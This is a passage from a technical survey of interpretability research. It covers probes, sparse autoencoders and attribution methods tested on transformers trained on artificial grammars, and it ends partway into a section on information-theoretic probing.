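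The attribution results suggest that the trained networks did more than count. A pure counter treats the two closing brackets in `(())` alike, so a score based only on its outputs couldn't consistently rank the first bracket's true partner above the other closing bracket. Three attribution methods ranked the true partner higher almost every time.

Attribution methods need only part of the grey-box assumption. Replacement-based scores depend only on the network's outputs, and any network that is perfect on identical symbols must use the first two symbols jointly, however it compares them. But these methods also feed the network strings with many errors, or with vectors of zeros in place of symbols. Training included neither, so perfect accuracy doesn't determine the network's outputs on those inputs. It also doesn't determine the slopes that Hessian methods measure.

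Perfect accuracy is much weaker evidence about the network's internal algorithm, as Wen and colleagues' bracket networks illustrate. Perfect accuracy doesn't show that the network stores the grammar's individual rules.

### A realistic grammar with exact probabilities

Jumelet's doctoral thesis, *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), pairs this study with a follow-up on a grammar much closer to English. In the follow-up, *Transparency at the Source* (2023), Jumelet and Zuidema derived a PCFG with 2.5 million rules from 500,000 automatically parsed sentences from books. An algorithm split the original 96 categories into 718 finer ones, so the grammar partly captures which words tend to occur together. Jumelet and Zuidema then generated 7.5 million sentences from the grammar and trained small transformers on them.

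Because they knew the true probabilities, they could calculate the lowest achievable perplexity, a measure of uncertainty expressed as a number of equally likely words. The best models came close to this limit. When predicting a hidden word from the words on both sides, the best model reached 71.1, against a limit of 63.9. When predicting the next word, the best model reached 192.8, against a limit of 183.1, although slow software restricted this comparison to 1,100 words.

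A probe on one of these models was about 90% accurate at identifying the part of speech of words that were not in the probe's training data. It was less reliable on words where the model's probabilities were further from the grammar's (a correlation of −0.51). Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that a competent model must represent parts of speech. The correlation does not establish this, since some words may be harder for both the model and the probe. The probe also did better on words that the grammar made more probable.

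The generated text is still not English. Models trained on the original book sentences reached much lower perplexities, 41.1 for hidden words and 115.0 for next words, which suggests that the grammar lost many useful cues. The study provides a setting for testing attribution methods on language-like data but doesn't test them.

### The inside-outside algorithm

Jumelet and Zuidema used the 1979 inside-outside algorithm to calculate the probability of a hidden word. The algorithm combines all possible parses of a sentence without listing them one by one. For example, it can use the five-rule grammar to calculate the probability of each word that could fill the blank in "the keys to the cabinet ___ here".

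1. The inside pass works upwards from short stretches of words to longer ones. For each stretch and category, it calculates the probability that the category would produce exactly those words. "The cabinet" is an SG with probability 1, and "the keys to the cabinet" is a PL with probability 0.4. The last four words could also be a complete sentence, "the cabinet is here", with probability 0.5.
2. The outside pass works downwards from the whole sentence. For each stretch and category, it calculates the probability of the category occurring there together with all the words outside the stretch. No rule places a sentence inside a larger phrase, so the candidate sentence "the cabinet is here" gets an outside probability of 0.
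3. At the gap, "is" therefore gets 0, while "are" gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Dividing by the total gives "are" a probability of 1.

The candidate "the cabinet is here" is an example of local ambiguity because the rules allow it as a phrase, but it isn't part of the sentence's actual tree. With larger grammars, a sentence may have several possible complete trees, and the algorithm then divides the probability among them.

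If every rule replaces a category with either one word or two categories, the inside probability of category A for words i to j is

in(A, i, j) = Σ P(A → B C) · in(B, i, k) · in(C, k+1, j),

summed over all categories B and C and all places k to divide the stretch. The outside probability is

out(A, i, j) = Σ P(B → A C) · in(C, j+1, k) · out(B, i, k) + Σ P(B → C A) · in(C, k, i−1) · out(B, k, j).

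The first sum covers cases where A is the left part of a larger phrase B, and the second covers cases where it is the right part. The index k is the far end of the neighbouring phrase C. Multiplying a stretch's inside and outside probabilities gives the probability that the grammar produces this sentence with category A over that stretch.

In *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) proved that no predictor can fill in hidden words in PCFG text better than this algorithm, because it gives the exact probabilities. Any other procedure that gives the same probabilities is equally good.

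Zhao and colleagues also designed a transformer that runs the algorithm. Its layers process increasingly long stretches of the sentence for the inside pass, then increasingly short ones for the outside pass. For an English grammar with 1,600 categories and sentences of 25 words, it needs about 50 layers with 1,600 attention heads each, whereas BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads. An approximate version needs only 15 heads per layer but still about two layers for every word of the longest sentence. It recovers phrases with an F1 score of 71%, compared with 79% for the exact algorithm. F1 combines the share of proposed phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases found.

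### Parse trees in trained networks

A probe that finds syntax in a model of natural text may be detecting word meanings that correlate with certain structures. To avoid this, Zhao and colleagues trained RoBERTa-style networks on text from an English-like PCFG. A linear probe on the 12-layer model recovered trees with an F1 of 71%. The inside-outside algorithm, given the full grammar, reached 82% on the same text. Probes on the input embeddings, before any processing in context, stayed below 41%.

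They also used a control task, in which the probe has to learn an arbitrary label for each word. Good performance on this task reflects the probe's own capacity and the identity of the words, not syntax. On natural sentences, a linear probe on the ninth layer was 80.1% accurate at a task used to reconstruct trees and 59.5% accurate on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of about 0.21. A small neural network used as a probe recovered better trees, but its selectivity never exceeded about 0.16, so some of its advantage may have come from the probe rather than from the model.

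Zhao and colleagues then tried to predict the algorithm's probability that a given stretch of words forms a phrase. A linear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the true values for two-word stretches, falling to 0.51 for ten words. A small neural probe did better on the long stretches, at 0.77. They take this as evidence that training encourages networks to approximate the algorithm.

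But linear probes on their one-layer network gave correlations nearly as high, 0.83 and 0.48, even though one layer is far too few for the construction they describe. The correlations are therefore weak evidence that a network runs the algorithm.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) used grammars that look much less like English but are harder to parse. Their trees have seven levels, and in the hardest grammar each level below the top has only three symbols. A typical string is about 250 symbols long and has many local ambiguities. Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks the size of GPT-2 Small to predict the next symbol, then used linear probes on the last layer to identify each symbol's category at every level of the tree and the ends of phrases.

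One control was a network with random, untrained weights. Another was a trained network with fixed attention, whose heads average over a set number of preceding symbols regardless of what they are. The probes' accuracy on the hardest grammar, in per cent, was:

| Level of the tree | Category, ordinary GPT | Category, fixed attention | Category, random weights | Phrase end, ordinary GPT | Phrase end, random weights |
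|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest phrases | 100 | 100 | 71.3 | 100 | 91.7 |
| Next level up | 97.6 | 98.2 | 49.9 | 98.3 | 85.6 |
| Middle | 94.3 | 95.8 | 44.6 | 98.8 | 94.8 |
| Next level up | 88.4 | 93.2 | 59.1 | 99.3 | 98.1 |
| Highest phrases | 85.9 | 93.5 | 68.6 | 99.7 | 99.4 |

The category results are well above the random baseline. The results for phrase ends are less informative, especially at the highest level, where accuracy is 99.7%, compared with 99.4% for an untrained network. Very few symbols end a phrase that large, so a probe can score well by nearly always predicting "no".

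These probes could combine activations from the whole string. Allen-Zhu and Li also restricted them to activations at the symbol that ends a phrase, or at that symbol and its immediate neighbours, and the probes still identified the phrase's category accurately. A left-to-right parser would have that information at the same point, since it can't identify a phrase reliably before reaching its end. Categories higher in the tree became readable only in later layers and later in training.

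The attention patterns were also consistent with a parsing algorithm. After subtracting the average attention for each distance, Allen-Zhu and Li found that symbols at the end of one phrase attended especially to the nearest ends of other phrases, a connection that a parser needs to join neighbouring phrases into a larger one. Allen-Zhu and Li describe the networks as using something like dynamic programming, which solves small subproblems and combines the stored results. The inside-outside algorithm is one example of this technique. But they acknowledge that the same calculation can be implemented in exponentially many ways, and that identifying the one a transformer uses is "nearly impossible".

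The network with fixed attention weakens the argument from attention patterns. It can't direct its attention to phrase ends, the pattern that looks like parsing, but it still learned the hardest grammar well and encoded its trees. Its tree categories were at least as readable as the ordinary GPT's, and on that grammar its predictions were about four times closer to the true probabilities, by a standard measure of divergence. Versions of GPT with better position information were closer still, so flexible attention does help.

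### How far trained networks implement the algorithm

Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, cite these two studies as having shown that transformers approximately implement the inside pass, which is a stronger conclusion than the probes support. They study how networks could learn such an algorithm, and propose that networks group together short sequences that have similar statistical relationships with the category at the top of the tree. Their theory predicts how much training data this requires, and their experiments with convolutional networks and transformers agreed with the prediction.

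*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) provides more direct evidence on how the algorithm is organized. The grammar has three layers of rules and eight symbols at each level. Every category can expand into two or three symbols, which allows 1,872 tree shapes. Parley trained GPT-2-style networks to predict the last symbol of each string, then tested them on the tree shape in which every category expands into three symbols. Only about one in 10,000 training strings has this shape.

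The loss fell in steps, and Parley could calculate the height of each plateau from the grammar. At first the networks used only the two preceding symbols, so they couldn't distinguish cases where the final three symbols formed one phrase from cases where only the last two did. If f is the fraction of all possible symbol combinations that the rules allow, this ambiguity adds about (1 − f) ln 2 to the loss. Later plateaus matched the loss of the inside-outside algorithm, first with access to only some layers of the rules and then with all of them.

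In networks with 6 and 12 layers, the highest category that the prediction depends on became readable by linear probes around the middle layer. The correct final symbol became gradually easier to read in the second half of the network. Parley interprets the first half as the inside pass and the second half as the outside pass. The order fits this interpretation, but the evidence comes only from probes. Showing that the later layers use the categories found in the middle layers would require an intervention on the middle layers.

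Networks trained only on strings with threefold branching were organized differently. They needed just three layers, one for each layer of the grammar, and had no separate second phase. Because their training strings all had the same shape, they did not need to work out where phrases begin and end. On the test strings, the best achievable loss is practically the same for both kinds of training, and both kinds of network reached it, so their scores on those strings alone would not reveal the difference.

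Learning in steps is not a reliable sign of a particular algorithm either. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026) found in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* that transformers learned one level at a time when each category had many likely rules, but learned everything in a single step when each category had only a few.

Two algorithms can even be optimal for the same grammar. *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies next-symbol prediction when all the trees have the same shape. One optimal method is belief propagation, which passes probabilities up the tree and then back down, much as inside-outside does when the shape is unknown. It takes 2L − 1 steps for a tree with L layers of rules. Another optimal method combines the whole downward pass into one final step and takes L + 1 steps.

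The activations of trained transformers resembled one method or the other, depending on the amount of training data and how often that data mixed two artificial languages in the same string. Doshi and colleagues expect the longer method to be more robust for natural language, where tree shapes vary.

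## Sparse autoencoders tested on artificial grammars

A sparse autoencoder learns its latents from activations alone, without the labels that a probe needs. The researcher then has to work out what each latent responds to. An artificial grammar helps with this because its rules suggest a short list of things that a network has to track, such as depth or part of speech, and the researcher can look for latents that match them.

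### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let x be an activation vector. The encoder turns it into a list of latent values z, and the decoder turns these back into an approximation of x:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are constant vectors, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each latent's direction is one column of D. The reconstruction x̂ is c plus the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's value. A latent for plural nouns would have a positive value at "keys" and zero at "cabinet", so it would add its direction only at "keys".

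Training minimizes the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² while keeping most latents at zero. There are two common ways to enforce this sparsity:

- L1 regularization adds a penalty, α(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₕ), to the loss. A larger α pushes more latents to zero, but it also shrinks the ones that remain active.
- Top-k keeps the k highest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero.

Neither version of the loss includes a term for grammar or for how the network later uses x. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, therefore treats recovering a known structure as a separate goal from reconstruction.

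### The clamping test

If a latent is active on adjectives and nothing else, it agrees with label truth. Clamping tests whether it also affects the output:

1. Run the network up to the layer that the autoencoder reads.
2. Encode the activation at each token.
3. Set the chosen latent to a fixed value and leave the others alone.
4. Decode the result, put it in place of the original activation, and run the remaining layers.

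In a grammar where only a noun can follow an adjective, raising a latent correctly labeled "adjective" should make nouns more likely as the next word. The experimenter also needs a run without step 3, because an inaccurate reconstruction can damage the output by itself.

### Latents for depth, counting and parts of speech

Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, ran this test on networks trained on three PCFGs. One was Dyck-2, which has two types of bracket and no limit on depth. Another, which they call Expr, consists of arithmetic expressions with the operator written first. Its operators take one, two or three operands, and its numbers are single digits. To know when an expression is complete, a reader can keep a count of how many more expressions are needed. The count starts at 1, and a symbol that takes n operands changes it by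 n − 1. For `bin 4 un 7`, where `bin` takes two operands and `un` takes one, it runs as follows:

| Symbol just read | Operands it takes | Expressions still needed |
|---|---|---|
| `bin` | 2 | 2 |
| `4` | 0 | 1 |
| `un` | 1 | 1 |
| `7` | 0 | 0 |

The third language was a fragment of English with six parts of speech and ten words in each. It had subjects, verbs and objects but no agreement, so it could test latents for parts of speech but not for number.

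For each language, Menon and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 128-dimensional activations. More than 99% of the strings these networks generated were valid. The autoencoders read the output of the first layer and had between 128 and 1,024 latents. Menon and colleagues inspected the latents by hand, guessed what each one represented, and measured how strongly its activity correlated with the guess.

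| Language | Proposed meaning of the latent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Expr | Exactly one more expression needed | 0.972 |
| Expr | Last symbol of the string | 0.984 |
| English | Verb | 0.964 |
| English | Adjective | 0.985 |
| English | Adverb | 0.999 |
| English | Conjunction | 0.932 |
| Dyck-2 | Depth of 11 or more | 0.924 |
| Dyck-2 | No unmatched bracket of one type | 0.925 |
| Dyck-2 | No unmatched bracket of the other type | 0.814 |

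The counting latent is a more impressive match than the part-of-speech latents. In the English fragment, a word's part of speech follows from the word itself, so a latent only has to respond to the same ten words every time. The counting latent can't rely on the digit alone, because the same digit can leave any number of expressions outstanding. Menon and colleagues take it as strong evidence that the network keeps a count, since finding these points without one would require a much more convoluted algorithm. Their argument rests on which algorithm is plausible rather than on observing the network use the count.

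The autoencoder that produced the English latents was also not very sparse. It allowed 128 of its 1,024 latents to be active at once, which equals the number of dimensions in the activation.

### Sensitivity to normalization

Whether an autoencoder worked at all depended heavily on how Menon and colleagues trained it. They measured reconstruction accuracy as the percentage of generated strings that remained valid when the autoencoder's output replaced the first block's. They compared L1 with top-k and varied which quantities they normalized, meaning rescaled to a standard size. One variant also had a pre-bias, a learned vector added before encoding and subtracted after decoding. These are averages over several autoencoder sizes and levels of sparsity:

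| What was normalized | Dyck-2, L1 | Dyck-2, top-k | Expr, L1 | Expr, top-k | English, L1 | English, top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 49.27 | 33.31 | 99.88 | 0.29 | 92.46 |
| Input and decoder, with pre-bias | 0.0 | 3.48 | 6.50 | 69.14 | 1.13 | 50.12 |
| Input | 0.01 | 50.02 | 0.06 | 99.76 | 0.01 | 80.79 |
| Input and reconstruction | 0.0 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

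For English with top-k autoencoders, accuracy fell from 92.46% to 0.37% when both the input and the reconstruction were normalized, even though the network and grammar were the same. Top-k beat L1 in 11 of 12 comparisons and produced nearly all the interpretable latents, although an L1 autoencoder produced the latent for the last symbol in Expr.

We know the network represents adjectives, because it couldn't generate this language correctly without treating them differently from other words. A researcher working with natural text would lack this ground truth, and could easily conclude from one of the bad settings that the network doesn't represent adjectives.

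### Clamping with no effect

Menon and colleagues then clamped the latents they had found. For the counting latent, they gave the network an unfinished expression and set the latent to zero, to its maximum observed value, or to minus that value. They included negative values in case the latent worked in the opposite direction from its label. A high value should have made the network stop after one more expression. The four examples they list needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the network produced that many at every setting.

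They had the network generate whole sentences with the adjective latent clamped at every word, testing 11 evenly spaced values between the two extremes. This barely changed the proportions of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech or the share of grammatical sentences. Latents for other parts of speech gave the same result.

Menon and colleagues conclude that these latents are merely correlated with the grammar, but this doesn't mean that the network doesn't use information about which words are adjectives. Step 4 replaces the entire output of the first block, so everything the second block receives comes through the autoencoder. A latent with the same value at every word can't provide that information. If the network still generates adjectives and follows them with nouns, the information must come from the other latents.

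They may supply it in another form, and ten latents that each respond to a single adjective would be enough. In Expr, the second block could use attention to compute the count from the preceding operators and digits, so a second counting latent isn't necessary.

Redundancy of this kind easily explains why setting a latent to zero changes nothing, but less obviously why setting it to its maximum also has no effect. Setting it to its maximum adds the latent's direction to every word, including verbs and pronouns, and should favour nouns if the second block responds to that direction. Perhaps the block doesn't respond, or perhaps one latent is too small a part of the activation when up to 128 are active. Clamping all the adjective latents together would help to distinguish these explanations, but Menon and colleagues did this only for autoencoders with a different training loss.

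Later work on pretrained models makes redundancy more plausible. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, found that groups of latents, not single ones, represent parts of speech. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that, in six language models, removing a latent that responds to one particular token generally lowered the model's score for that token. However, the same token's latent could be necessary in one family of autoencoders and redundant in another, so a null result may reflect the autoencoder more than the model.

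### Training latents to have effects

Menon and colleagues' remedy was to add a third term to the loss, alongside reconstruction error and sparsity. Let l₁ be the latents at one token and l₂ the most similar set of latents elsewhere in the same string. Let g be the rest of the computation, from the decoder to the network's scores for the next token. The causal term is the squared difference between

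g(λl₁ + (1 − λ)l₂) and λg(l₁) + (1 − λ)g(l₂),

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If one mixes the latents of two tokens in the proportion 30 to 70, the network's outputs should mix in the same proportion.

In the English fragment, raising latents for three parts of speech had the effects the grammar predicts. Raising adjective latents produced more nouns, raising verb latents produced fewer verbs, and raising adverb latents produced more conjunctions and adverbs. The main experiment clamped one adjective latent. The autoencoders had several latents for each part of speech, so Menon and colleagues also clamped random subsets, for instance 2, 4, 8 or 15 at once.

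The share of grammatical sentences dropped sharply as soon as the clamp had a clear effect. Menon and colleagues link the drop to the general difficulty of separating properties that are correlated in training data. But a perfect adjective latent would cause the same drop. Clamping it high at every word makes the network treat every word as an adjective and add a noun after each one, and this grammar never allows two nouns in a row.

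Training with the causal term produced no interpretable latents for nouns, pronouns or conjunctions, and none at all in Dyck-2 or Expr. Menon and colleagues explain this convincingly. The term rewards latents whose effect on the output is close to linear, and attention is less linear than an MLP, so it favours latents that act through the MLP. What can follow an adjective, verb or adverb is the same everywhere in the sentence, so the MLP can handle it without information from other words, but what can follow a noun depends on whether the noun is a subject or an object, which requires that information.

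They checked this by clamping an adjective latent and passing on only part of the resulting change. Changing only the MLP's output reproduced the full effect almost exactly, with a divergence of 0.0065 between the two sets of predictions, while changing only the attention output left a divergence of 1.38. If the explanation is right, the same training would probably miss a latent for the grammatical number of a distant subject, because that information can reach the verb only through attention.

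### What each type of autoencoder can find

The failures of L1 and top-k may have a geometric cause. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, analyze the region of activation space in which a latent is active. For a latent to match a category, this region has to contain the activations of that category and exclude the others. The possible shapes of the region depend on the type of autoencoder:

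| Type | When a latent is active | What a category must look like |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Its encoder score is positive | A flat boundary separates it from all other categories |
| JumpReLU | Its encoder score exceeds a learned threshold | The same |
| TopK | Its score is among the k highest | It lies in its own range of angles and needs about as many dimensions as other categories |

Hindupur and colleagues showed the problem with flat boundaries in a simple two-dimensional test, with six clusters of points arranged around a centre, alternately near and far. A straight line can cut off an outer cluster but not an inner one. ReLU and JumpReLU latents identified an outer cluster perfectly, with an F1 of 1, but never scored above 0.5 on an inner one. In another test, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of the variation within a cluster only when k was larger than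 the cluster's number of dimensions, so no small k worked for all of them.

The autoencoder SpaDE was designed to avoid both restrictions. It measures the distance from an activation to learned reference points and divides a total value of 1 among the closest points. The number of active latents can vary, and a latent can be active only in a small area around its reference point.

Hindupur and colleagues tried all four types of sparse autoencoder on new two-layer transformers trained on Menon and colleagues' English fragment. The activations for each part of speech formed clusters, which differed in their number of dimensions. As the theory predicts, TopK required a different k for each part of speech to reconstruct it well. SpaDE's best latents had an F1 score of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU had lower scores, and their best level of sparsity differed between parts of speech. In every type except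 SpaDE, some latents for different parts of speech tended to be active together.

Hindupur and colleagues reported the best results from a range of settings for the other types, but kept SpaDE's settings from their earlier synthetic tests, so tuning did not favour SpaDE. The categories do suit it, though, because each word in this grammar belongs to exactly one part of speech, whereas in English "keys" can be a noun, plural and a subject at once. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on mutually exclusive categories. They also didn't clamp the latents in this experiment, so a perfect F1 is evidence that a latent's label is correct, not that the latent affects the output.

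A search for a grammatical latent can fail for several reasons. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* lists four: the activations the researcher chose to analyze, the restrictions built into the autoencoder, its training data, and the way it encodes activations. Supplying labels during training can help. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes a test with known combinations of word and syntactic position, such as "actor" as the subject. Latents from an autoencoder that had these combinations as extra training targets matched them better than top-k latents did. This is unsurprising, but it means that ordinary training missed some structure that was present.

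### Planted directions that are not grammatical

Grammar provides the right labels but not the right directions in activation space. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders recover directions planted in artificial data, which they generated without a grammar or a language model. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and created each activation by adding together about 20 of them at varying strengths. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones to match the data.

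In the more realistic version, some directions occurred far more often than others. The reconstructions from all four architectures explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. But TopK recovered 43% of the planted directions, while JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9%. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents per batch instead of per input, and Matryoshka trains nested sets of latents. The recovered directions were almost all among the most frequent ones. If the same holds for language models, latents for rare constructions will be the hardest to find.

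When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, yet the three failing architectures still explained about 67% of the variance. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong directions.

The planted directions occurred independently of one another, which Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They also tested the architectures on a benchmark with correlated and hierarchical features, and TopK again came closest to the true directions.

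### Random baselines on a language model

A real language model has no known directions to recover, so Korznikov and colleagues asked whether trained autoencoders at least outperform partly random ones. They used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and autoencoders with 73,728 latents. One baseline kept a random decoder fixed during training, and another kept a random encoder fixed. In a third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

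The best baselines nearly matched fully trained autoencoders on three common tests:

- For interpretability, one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it. The scores were 0.87 for the baseline and 0.90 for the trained autoencoder.
- Sparse probing predicts a property of a text, such as its topic or sentiment, from a single latent. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72.
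- Causal editing swaps latents between two inputs to change one fact and leave others intact, for instance moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French. The scores were 0.73 and 0.72.

These figures don't all come from the same baseline. The detailed results for BatchTopK, averaged over three random seeds, are more mixed:

| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
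|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Sparse probing | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

Only the soft-frozen decoder matched the trained autoencoder on causal editing, but its directions are not purely random, because training can still change them substantially. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, and the causal editing score fell only to 0.681, but even this limit allows a similarity of 0.31 to a learned direction.

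The sparse probing result is harder to dismiss because a fully fixed random decoder came within 0.03 of the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues argue that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any property by chance. Menon and colleagues had at most 1,024 latents and found correlations mostly above 0.9, so chance is a less likely explanation for their results. But they had no random baseline. Training one on the same networks would show how much of the match between latents and parts of speech depends on learned directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests rather than a conclusive judgment against sparse autoencoders.

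### How well benchmark scores track true recovery

A score used in place of ground truth should at least rise when recovery improves. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked this for SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders of five types on artificial activations with 16,384 known features, many of them arranged in hierarchies. These features are not grammatical either. To measure recovery, Chanin paired each autoencoder's directions with true ones and averaged their similarity. Chanin then calculated the rank correlation between this measure and each benchmark score across the autoencoders, where 1 would mean that both put them in the same order.

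| Test | Setting | Rank correlation with true recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for one feature | 1 latent | 0.70 |
| Sparse probing for one feature | 16 latents | 0.49 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 10 latents removed | −0.03 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 500 latents removed | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 10 latents removed | 0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 500 latents removed | −0.64 |

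Sparse probing, the test most like matching a latent to a grammatical label, did reasonably well, but its scores saturated. With 16 latents, almost every trained autoencoder was more than 99% accurate at detecting a single feature, although true recovery varied from 0.56 to 0.79. Autoencoders that match a label almost perfectly can therefore still differ considerably in recovery.

The other two tests in the table remove latents and measure the effect on probes. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether removing the latents for one category harms that category's probe more than probes for related categories. Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe trained on two properties that always occur together, such as being male and being a doctor, and checks whether removing the latents for one property corrects the bias. On this second test, at the standard setting of 10 latents, 11 of the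 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than a perfect one that Chanin built from the true features. On Gemma-2-2B, with 500 latents removed, scores on both tests fell as training progressed. Chanin advises against using either test.

Random variation limits the comparisons too. When Chanin repeated SAEBench's original sparse probing test on a single autoencoder with different random seeds, the results implied that two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Korznikov and colleagues' random baseline and trained autoencoder differed by only 0.03, though they averaged over three seeds. A newer version of the test, with 113 datasets instead of 5, reduced the threshold to 0.004. Chanin couldn't check the interpretability and causal editing scores against recovery of the true features, because both scores need a real language model or natural text, where those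 features are unknown.

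## Probes tested against annotated sentences

For natural text, the ground-truth labels come mostly from treebanks, which are collections of sentences in which linguists have marked each word's part of speech and each sentence's syntax tree. Researchers have often treated a probe's accuracy on these labels as a measure of how much grammar the network represents. Since 2019, they have found several other reasons a probe might score well and have tightened their tests in response.

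### Two probes and their labels

The Penn Treebank, a standard source for English, consists of newspaper text. Its training portion has about 950,000 words, each with one of 45 tags, including separate tags for singular and plural nouns. The Universal Dependencies project annotates sentences in many languages with dependency trees, using a single scheme. Its English Web Treebank has 16,622 hand-annotated sentences from blogs and other websites.

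The simplest part-of-speech probe is a linear classifier. It multiplies a word's activation vector h by a matrix A and adds a constant vector b. The result, Ah + b, contains 45 scores, one for each tag, and the tag with the highest score is the probe's prediction. Training adjusts only A and b, not the network. A more powerful probe has a hidden layer between the activation and the scores, so it can learn distinctions that a linear probe can't.

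Trees are harder to predict because they consist of relations between words. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, turned the problem into one of predicting distances. The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path between them. In Universal Dependencies, "The keys to the cabinet rattle" has five links: each "the" attaches to its noun, "to" attaches to "cabinet", "cabinet" to "keys", and "keys" to "rattle". Leaving out the articles, the distances are:

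| | keys | to | cabinet | rattle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| to | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| cabinet | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| rattle | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The structural probe is a matrix B, which maps each activation to a point in a new space. Its predicted distance between words i and j is the squared distance between their points:

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training adjusts B to minimize the average difference between d and the tree distance over all pairs of words in a sentence. Squaring the distance makes an exact match possible for any tree, because each link can have its own direction at right angles to the others. For example, "rattle" could be at (0, 0, 0), "keys" at (1, 0, 0), "cabinet" at (1, 1, 0) and "to" at (1, 1, 1). The squared distances between these points equal those in the table.

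The predicted tree is the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total predicted distance. The usual score, the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), is the share of annotated links that this tree contains, ignoring their direction and type. A probe that joined "rattle" to "cabinet" instead of "keys" would still score 80% on this sentence, even though it missed the link that determines agreement.

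Hewitt and Manning found suitable transformations for BERT and for ELMo, an earlier recurrent model, but not for their baselines. They took this as evidence that whole syntax trees are implicit in the geometry of the activations.

### Random labels as a control

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network has learned. If the activations identify each word, a powerful probe could memorize which tag goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to measure how well probes can memorize such pairings. Zhao and colleagues later used it on their tree probes.

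For part-of-speech tagging, each word gets a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Keys" might always count as a preposition and "cabinet" as an adverb. On the first recurrent layer of ELMo, the accuracy on real and random tags and the difference between them, the selectivity, were in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
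| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added only 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags but made the probe much better at memorizing. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes at the time, didn't reliably help. For tree links, the control task randomly chose whether each word would always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer was slightly more accurate on these arbitrary links (93.0%) than on the real ones (92.3%).

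Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers differently. With the linear probe, ELMo's first recurrent layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may be more accurate because word identity is easier to read from it. Researchers have since applied control tasks to interventions.

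### Counting bits instead of correct answers

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose Alice has both the activations and the tags, while Bob has only the activations. The measure is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to recover every tag. She needs fewer bits when a simple rule links the activations to the tags than when Bob has to memorize them.

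One way to calculate this is the online code:

1. Alice sends the tags for the first 0.1% of the data without any compression, which takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits, per tag.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the tags sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A tag to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing.
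4. They retrain on the larger set and repeat, roughly doubling the amount of data each time, until Bob has all the tags.

A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code. Another version, the variational code, adds the number of bits needed to describe the probe's weights to the number needed to encode the tags.

Voita and Titov used a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a type with very low selectivity, and got these results for ELMo:

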